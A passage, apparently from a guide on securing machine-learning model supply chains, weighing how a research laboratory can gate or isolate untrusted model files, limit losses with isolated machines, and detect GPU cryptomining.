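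**The research laboratory** is the hardest case. Its staff want new designs, old pickle files and models from unknown developers, and some of them may study malicious models on purpose. A strict gate would block a large share of their work. The table suggests that the gate would still be worth using if they work on ordinary machines that hold passwords and unpublished results, because the laboratory takes more risks and has a lot to lose.

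Moving the experiments to isolated machines cuts the loss from $2 million to $100,000, and the same gate then costs more than nine times what it saves. The laboratory can allow almost any model on these machines, as long as they hold no passwords and can't send data out. Researchers who need to publish their own models can do so from a separate machine. A model that somebody wants to use in a product, or on a machine with real data, should go through the kind of review the bank uses.

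The main thing left to steal is computing time on the graphics cards. Mining software needs an outside connection to earn money, so the network restrictions should stop most of it, and unexplained activity on the cards at night would reveal any that gets through. Detecting it a few minutes late does little harm, because it steals computing time gradually, unlike a program that only has to copy a password once.
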